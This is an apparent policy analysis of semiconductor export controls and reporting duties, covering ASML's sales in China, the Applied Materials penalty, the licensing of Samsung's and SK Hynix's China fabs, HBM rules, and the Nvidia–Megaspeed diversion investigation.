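The Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur found that in 2024 ASML supplied a machine component to a research institute of CETC, a Chinese state defence electronics group. Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China* describes the institute's work on military chips. In February 2024, ASML also delivered a DUV machine to the Shenzhen International Quantum Academy, which studies highly precise sensors that could help detect submarines. Other customers included SiEn and a subsidiary of SMIC, which the United States links to supplying the Chinese armed forces.

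In written replies published by Nieuwsuur (2025), ASML said that the items on the programme's list were older, generic parts and materials that needed no licence. It declined to discuss the buyers, saying that it never shared information about customers, although it had recently given such information to Congress. ASML also said that suppliers could not judge whether a Chinese chipmaker should fall under export controls, and that governments were responsible for national security. It did not answer questions about how it investigated Chinese customers or whether it knew of their military ties.

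The Dutch foreign ministry called exports to China's defence industry "undesirable for several reasons". But it said that not every component of a machine was strategically important, and that it did not check products that needed no licence. Nieuwsuur could not determine which type of DUV machine the quantum academy had received or whether ASML had needed permission to ship it.

Van der Lugt criticised the programme for not identifying the components or the machines they were for. She argued that buyers could often get spare parts second-hand, and that the Dutch government had neither the staff nor the expertise to check every part. These are good reasons not to assume that a spare part gave the Chinese army a new capability, but they don't justify the government not knowing who bought it.

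ASML's main defence would also be a poor argument against a duty to report. To report that a CETC institute had bought a part, the company would only have to give an official the buyer's name and the part number. It would not have to judge whether the sale was dangerous.

### Older machines that can make advanced chips

ASML also told Nieuwsuur that it sold Chinese chipmakers old technology that could not make the most advanced chips. This is true but leaves out that SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without an EUV machine, using a process good enough for Huawei's AI processors. That process uses multi-patterning, which prints one fine layer in several coarser steps, and is slow and wastes many chips. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's newer 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with as few as 20 percent of the chips working.

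Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion DUV machines from ASML in 2024. Many were older NXT:1980i models. Chinese orders for these nearly tripled that year, while orders for the restricted 2050i and 2100i fell to zero. Washington required a licence for the older models only when they were going to certain advanced fabs. Other Chinese fabs could buy them without one to make ordinary chips, even if the machines could also print 7-nanometre chips.

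A few of these machines could make a large number of AI chips. According to the American Enterprise Institute, one machine can make up to 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year, and Huawei wants 1.6 million processor dies in 2026. Suppose a wafer holds 80 dies, one in five works, and each wafer needs 80 passes on these machines. Huawei would then need 100,000 wafers and eight million passes, which fewer than four machines running nonstop could complete in a year. Repairs and delays would raise that number, but an authority that knew where all 90 machines were could still easily miss the few that were printing AI chips.

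From September 2024, ASML had to apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licenses to export its NXT:1970i and 1980i machines, according to *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). Dutch officials would therefore receive the buyer's name and intended use first, and US officials would depend more on Dutch willingness to share this information.

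ASML's records won't cover machines that Chinese companies make. In *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, Sterling reported in July 2026 that a Chinese state-owned company planned to build five immersion DUV machines that year and 20 in 2027, compared with the 131 that ASML sold in 2025. But if fewer than four machines can print enough wafers for Huawei's target, even five less productive Chinese ones could matter.

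### Applied Materials and the legal line

BIS has punished Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, for selling to SMIC, which BIS put on its Entity List in December 2020. Applied makes ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026), Applied and its South Korean subsidiary made 56 unlicensed shipments or attempted shipments to SMIC and its subsidiaries between November 2020 and July 2022.

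Applied began building the machines in the United States, then sent them to South Korea for assembly and testing. Its Korean subsidiary then shipped them to China. Applied argued that the work in South Korea made the machines foreign products, which might not need an American licence. BIS rejected this argument, partly because the Korean plant had added few or no parts from outside the United States.

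The shipments were worth about $126 million, and Applied agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252.5 million, the legal maximum. Seagate and Bosch had each settled for no more than half the value of their sales. Applied must also carry out two internal audits and could lose its export privileges for three years if it breaks the settlement. The managers responsible no longer work at Applied, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The Justice Department and the US financial regulator closed their investigations without taking action.

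ASML's sales to restricted Chinese companies in 2024 were worth almost 24 times as much as Applied's shipments, but no authority has publicly accused ASML of making those sales illegally. The Netherlands does not automatically apply the American Entity List, and Washington exempts Dutch exports from many of its rules on foreign-made equipment. Despite its criticism, the House committee wrote that it did not claim any toolmaker had broken American, Dutch or Japanese law.

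| Conduct | Legal position |
|---|---|
| ASML's extra DUV sales in 2023 | The Dutch government reportedly permitted them; the alleged breach concerns an informal understanding |
| ASML's parts for a CETC institute | ASML says they needed no licence |
| ASML's DUV machine for the quantum academy | Unclear whether it needed a licence |
| An EUV machine or EUV-specific parts in China | Unlicensed exports would be illegal; ASML denies any, and US officials have shown no evidence |
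| Applied's ion implanters for SMIC | BIS called the exports illegal and imposed the maximum penalty |

American politicians have continued to object to legal sales. In April 2026 Moolenaar urged the secretary of state to stop DUV shipments ASML planned for the autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, told The Economist that he supported "making it illegal to do this" rather than asking companies nicely.

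A register that covered every machine would include both ASML's lawful sales and Applied's unlawful ones. Applied argued that it needed no licence for its shipments, so it did not apply to BIS for one. If Applied had been required to report each machine's serial number and destination, regardless of where it finished building the machine, BIS could have learned within months of the first delivery that the machines were going to SMIC.

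## SK Hynix, Samsung and Nvidia under export controls

SK Hynix and Samsung buy the kind of equipment that ASML and Applied Materials sell. Their memory plants in China rely on machines covered by American export rules, so they need US permission to keep the plants supplied. In return, they have accepted inspections and told US officials what they plan to buy. In the case of Nvidia and its customer Megaspeed, by contrast, investigators asked for records only after they had become suspicious.

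### Validated end-user status

Export control agencies normally license one shipment or one contract at a time. In 2007 BIS created the validated end-user programme, which let suppliers send approved goods to a foreign plant without individual licences after officials had vetted the plant once. A committee from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments ran the programme, according to the notice that later removed the Korean plants from it (Federal Register, 2025).

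A company that wanted this status had to describe its ownership and business, list the goods it needed and explain how it would use them. It also had to keep records, promise to respect limits on how it used the goods, and agree to let American officials inspect the site. Firms that re-exported goods to the plant under the programme reported the quantities and values to BIS each year.

A compute agreement could require similar reports from a fab, but these reports covered only the equipment a plant received and did not include its chip output. BIS could learn that a plant had received new etching machines without learning how many wafers it processed.

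The inspections also depended on China, because a plant owner's consent alone was never enough for American inspectors to enter. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the Commerce Department had no agreement with China on visits under this programme. The two governments later agreed on procedures.

The status became much more valuable after October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Samsung and SK Hynix first received one-year exemptions. In 2023 BIS widened their validated end-user status to cover nearly everything the plants needed except EUV equipment, with no expiry date. The wider status applied to Samsung's flash-memory plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's plants in Wuxi and Dalian. SK Hynix completed its purchase of the Dalian plant from Intel in 2025, according to the law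 firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

### Why the companies lost it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 29 August 2025 that the status would end on 31 December. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), BIS called the arrangement a loophole and said that removing it would put these companies on a par with their competitors. It did not accuse Samsung or SK Hynix of breaking any condition.

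Samsung and SK Hynix had accepted inspections and record-keeping, but they lost the permission they received in return because a new administration disliked the policy. This sets a bad precedent for trading permission for disclosure, since a chipmaker that expects the same treatment has less reason to disclose information. A treaty could address this by letting members withdraw a permission only after a violation or with several years' notice to the company.

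### The annual licences

The replacement gives BIS more information in advance. TrendForce, citing the South Korean newspaper Hankyung, reports that the companies must submit the types and quantities of equipment they need for the year, and that the US government then decides what to approve. American officials had estimated that ordinary licensing could require up to 1,000 approvals a year for these plants.

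Washington granted Samsung and SK Hynix licences to ship chipmaking tools to China in 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. Nam (2026) explains in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* that the licences limit quantities and exclude equipment for upgrading a plant's technology or expanding its capacity.

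If SK Hynix asks for 40 etching machines to replace old ones in Wuxi, BIS can compare this with the previous year's request and ask why the plant needs so many. It can later check the toolmakers' shipments, and if 50 machines have arrived, either SK Hynix or a supplier would have to account for the extra ten. Under the old programme, BIS had no approved quantity to compare the deliveries with.

The limits do not make clear what counts as expansion. SK Hynix wants to put more equipment in an existing, empty cleanroom in Dalian. The company regards this as using space it already has, while the US government sees a possible capacity increase or upgrade. A treaty that capped production would raise the same question at every half-empty fab, so its annex would need to specify whether the cap applied to floor space, installed machines or wafers.

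Licence applications also do not reveal everything that happens in a plant. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that both companies were increasing their spending on flash-memory lines in China through 2027 and upgrading existing lines. This does not necessarily break the licence terms, which restrict only equipment that needs American permission. But an official who relied on the licence files could miss an upgrade made with Chinese machines.

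By early December 2026, neither company appeared to have announced a licence for 2027. The old status had ended, the licences in force covered only 2026, and approval for the extra equipment for Dalian was still pending.

### Permission in exchange for disclosure

The exchange works because a memory plant can't run for long without spare parts and replacement machines. BIS can put pressure on SK Hynix by taking longer to answer its requests, without having to prove a violation or collect a fine.

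The same leverage can serve other purposes. *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that SK Hynix argued that more production in Dalian would help pay for new memory plants in New York. Approval for the extra production didn't come. *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that in December SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, gave up its option to lease land for the $45 billion project. The article quotes Chinese analysts who blame the American controls. Solidigm said only that it was looking at possible sites around the world.

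Whatever the reason for Solidigm's decision, the talks about Dalian had come to cover both export controls and investment in New York. If a compute agreement relied on such permissions, a company might reasonably fear that a government would ask for full disclosure first and then for more.

SK Hynix needs China's permission for almost everything else it does in Wuxi and Dalian. Chinese data law limits what it can tell Washington about production there. If it got American equipment by agreeing not to expand, Chinese officials might see it as a foreign company helping to hold back China's chip industry.

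TrendForce reports that the US Commerce Department presented its plan for annual licences to South Korean officials, which gave them a chance to influence what Samsung and SK Hynix would disclose to a foreign government. Such consultation could be useful in a treaty, since Seoul could insist on the same form for both companies and refuse questions that would expose protected technology. It would have less influence over later American demands.

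These plants make ordinary memory, so an authority could learn little about the supply of AI accelerators even from perfect plant records. It would need records of the companies' HBM sales.

### Controls on HBM

Since December 2024, the United States has required a licence to send HBM to China, including HBM made in South Korea. BIS measures each stack by its "memory bandwidth density", which is the data it can move per second divided by the area it covers. The control applies above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack that moves 800 gigabytes per second and covers 110 square millimetres has a density of about 7.3. BIS said every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

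This limit is easier to apply than the one for processors because SK Hynix designs its own memory and knows its speed and size. TSMC depends on its customers' datasheets for this information.

But the control gives BIS little information about the HBM that matters most. SK Hynix needs no licence under this rule to send stacks to Taiwan for Nvidia's accelerators, and those deliveries are a large part of its business. BIS would receive an application for a sale to China, which it would probably refuse, but it would receive no information under the rule about the millions of stacks that go elsewhere. A compute agreement would have to require reports on the permitted sales too.

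Under the rule, HBM that has been joined to a processor falls under the limits for processors instead, and a package with a weak enough processor may need no licence. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis alleged that intermediaries were exploiting this, with Taiwanese companies packaging Samsung HBM with a cheap processor and shipping it to China, where the buyers could remove the memory and use it in AI accelerators. Samsung's sales records could still have been accurate, because they would show a sale to a distributor.

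SemiAnalysis also estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks before the ban. At eight stacks each, this would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. An authority that began counting HBM in 2025 would have missed the whole stockpile, and might have been unable to explain how Huawei was making accelerators with so little recorded memory.

### What is known about SK Hynix's compliance

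The clearest public evidence about SK Hynix comes from laboratory teardowns. In 2023 TechInsights, the Canadian firm that later found TSMC's die in a Huawei processor, took apart a new Huawei phone and found SK Hynix memory inside. SK Hynix said it had stopped doing business with Huawei when the American restrictions took effect, and that it was investigating. In 2025 TechInsights found older HBM from both SK Hynix and Samsung in samples of the Ascend 910C. Both companies said they followed the export rules.

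Neither discovery shows that SK Hynix sold anything to Huawei after the restrictions began. The parts could have come from old stock or through a distributor, and memory is easier to resell than a custom processor. TSMC could match the die in the Ascend 910B to one customer's orders because it had made that design for nobody else. But SK Hynix sells the same memory to many customers, so it would need a serial number or batch code to find the buyer.

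BIS announced no penalty against SK Hynix over these parts in 2023 or 2025. That is weak evidence of good compliance, since a regulator can take years to bring a case and may issue only a warning. The findings show that a memory maker can answer honestly about its own customers and still be unable to explain how its product reached Huawei.

### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that runs data centres with Nvidia chips. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. American officials suspected it of passing some of them to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export rules.

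According to the joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. That month American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

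Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has since told lawmakers that US authorities sought records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). If so, Nvidia had reason to examine Megaspeed about six months before it stopped selling to the company.

Nvidia points out that nobody ordered it to stop supplying Megaspeed. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the company's statement that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and that Nvidia had received no "is informed" letter about it, which BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia therefore did more than the law clearly required, and gave up a large buyer. But it knew by then that investigators were interested, and it had more orders for its best chips than it could fill. Like TSMC when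 it stopped shipments to Sophgo, Nvidia acted quickly once an outsider had pointed to the problem.

Stopping the sales could also have alerted Megaspeed and led it to move its chips before inspectors could count them. The joint statement gives only the month of the block and the inspection, so it is unclear which came first. A compute agreement would need to settle whether a seller should immediately cut off a buyer it suspects or wait until inspectors have visited.

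### Contact between Nvidia and the investigators

In August 2025 Teter emailed the Commerce agents working on the case. According to a New York Times report summarised in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), Teter told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the senior official overseeing their agency, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow the rules strictly. Some officials thought the contact could taint the investigation.

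The evidence that the email ended Commerce's work is weaker than the headline of Stanciuc's article suggests. The Times's sources say that Commerce paused because the Justice Department asked it to, and prosecutors often ask for this when a case becomes criminal. Nvidia told Reuters that it consults officials to answer questions, provide information and ask for guidance, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

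Nvidia's motives are also in dispute. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies this. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, was asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to her. He answered that one "must consider the possibility", according to the Republican majority's summary, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee as *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). The quoted answer does not confirm that this happened.

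Even if the contact was innocent, a company whose records were being examined could reach the investigators' superior and then the investigators. TSMC or ASML could probably do the same in Taipei or The Hague, where each matters even more to the national economy. A treaty body could reduce this risk by requiring companies to send any comments on an open case through one office that logs them.

Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and said it had received "limited information or assistance". Singapore could question Megaspeed, which is based there, but it was the United States that could get the seller's records. A state investigating a buyer would therefore want a treaty to give it the right to see what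 the seller had reported.

### What Nvidia's executives told Congress

Jensen Huang answered questions from two House committees for 11 hours on 1 December 2026. He could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made or why it had stopped selling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The head of a company that size may well not know the details of one account, but having to sign a quarterly report on large buyers would have given him a reason to find out.

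Huang and Teter also disagreed under questioning about when Huang learned of the block on Megaspeed. Huang said he had learned of it "quite a bit later". Teter, interviewed under oath the next day, said he had told Huang "right away" and that Huang had accepted it, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). A dated entry in a compliance log could resolve such a disagreement without relying on either man's memory.

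On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers. He said the people who end up using the chips are often "not my customers". He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them.

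This was a change, since Huang had earlier denied that chips were being diverted, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Gioino reports that Huang's prepared statement for the House interview still said that, to his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. The new position and the prepared statement could both be true, since other companies could have done the smuggling. They also show how much a seller's knowledge of diversion depends on what it tries to learn. Huang told the senators that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had discovered through recent news reports.

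Nvidia now offers a system called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang said can help verify where chips are and who has them. He conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it. Smugglers would presumably refuse it, so the system would be most useful if sellers had to make it a condition of sale.

A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Nobody had announced charges against Megaspeed by the start of December, but the criminal investigation of the company was still open, and several congressional committees were conducting their own inquiries.

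### Licence reports and records requests

| | Validated status | Annual licence | Records request |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials learn something | On application, then yearly | Before shipment | After they become suspicious |
| What they learn | Equipment sent to a plant | Equipment a plant plans to buy | Whatever they ask for that the company has kept |
| What a company risks by refusing | Loss of the status | No equipment | Penalties under export law |

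A records request can cover much more than a form, because investigators can ask for emails, delivery notes and sales through intermediaries, and the company can't know in advance what they will want. But investigators have to suspect someone first, which in the Megaspeed case took until 2024. The broad request to Nvidia came only in May 2025.

With routine quarterly reports from Nvidia, officials could have raised the question sooner. Assuming that an accelerator and its share of the surrounding hardware cost $40,000, $2 billion would have bought about 50,000 of them. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts, so Megaspeed would have needed about 50 megawatts of data-centre power. Officials could have asked to see the data centres.

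The two companies also have different incentives. SK Hynix wants its equipment, so it has a strong reason to file a complete application on time, though it may describe an expansion as maintenance. Nvidia had already been paid when investigators asked for its records, and a full answer could only create trouble for it. Destroying or falsifying the records would be a crime, but a company can still answer slowly and narrowly. An agreement would therefore work best if it required sales figures as a condition of each licence and kept the power to demand records when the figures look wrong.

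Companies would want to know who else might read either kind of disclosure. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published confidential details from AMD's and Nvidia's applications to sell advanced chips to China, arguing that withholding them would be "contrary to the national interest". According to Hunterbrook's *Congress Releases Confidential Files Detailing Requests by AMD and Nvidia* (2026), the details included AMD's assurance to the Commerce Department that the risk of diversion was "low". Hunterbrook's affiliated fund was betting against AMD's shares at the time, but the committee's release doesn't depend on Hunterbrook's reporting. If SK Hynix's reports to a treaty body passed through the Commerce Department, Congress might be able to publish those too.
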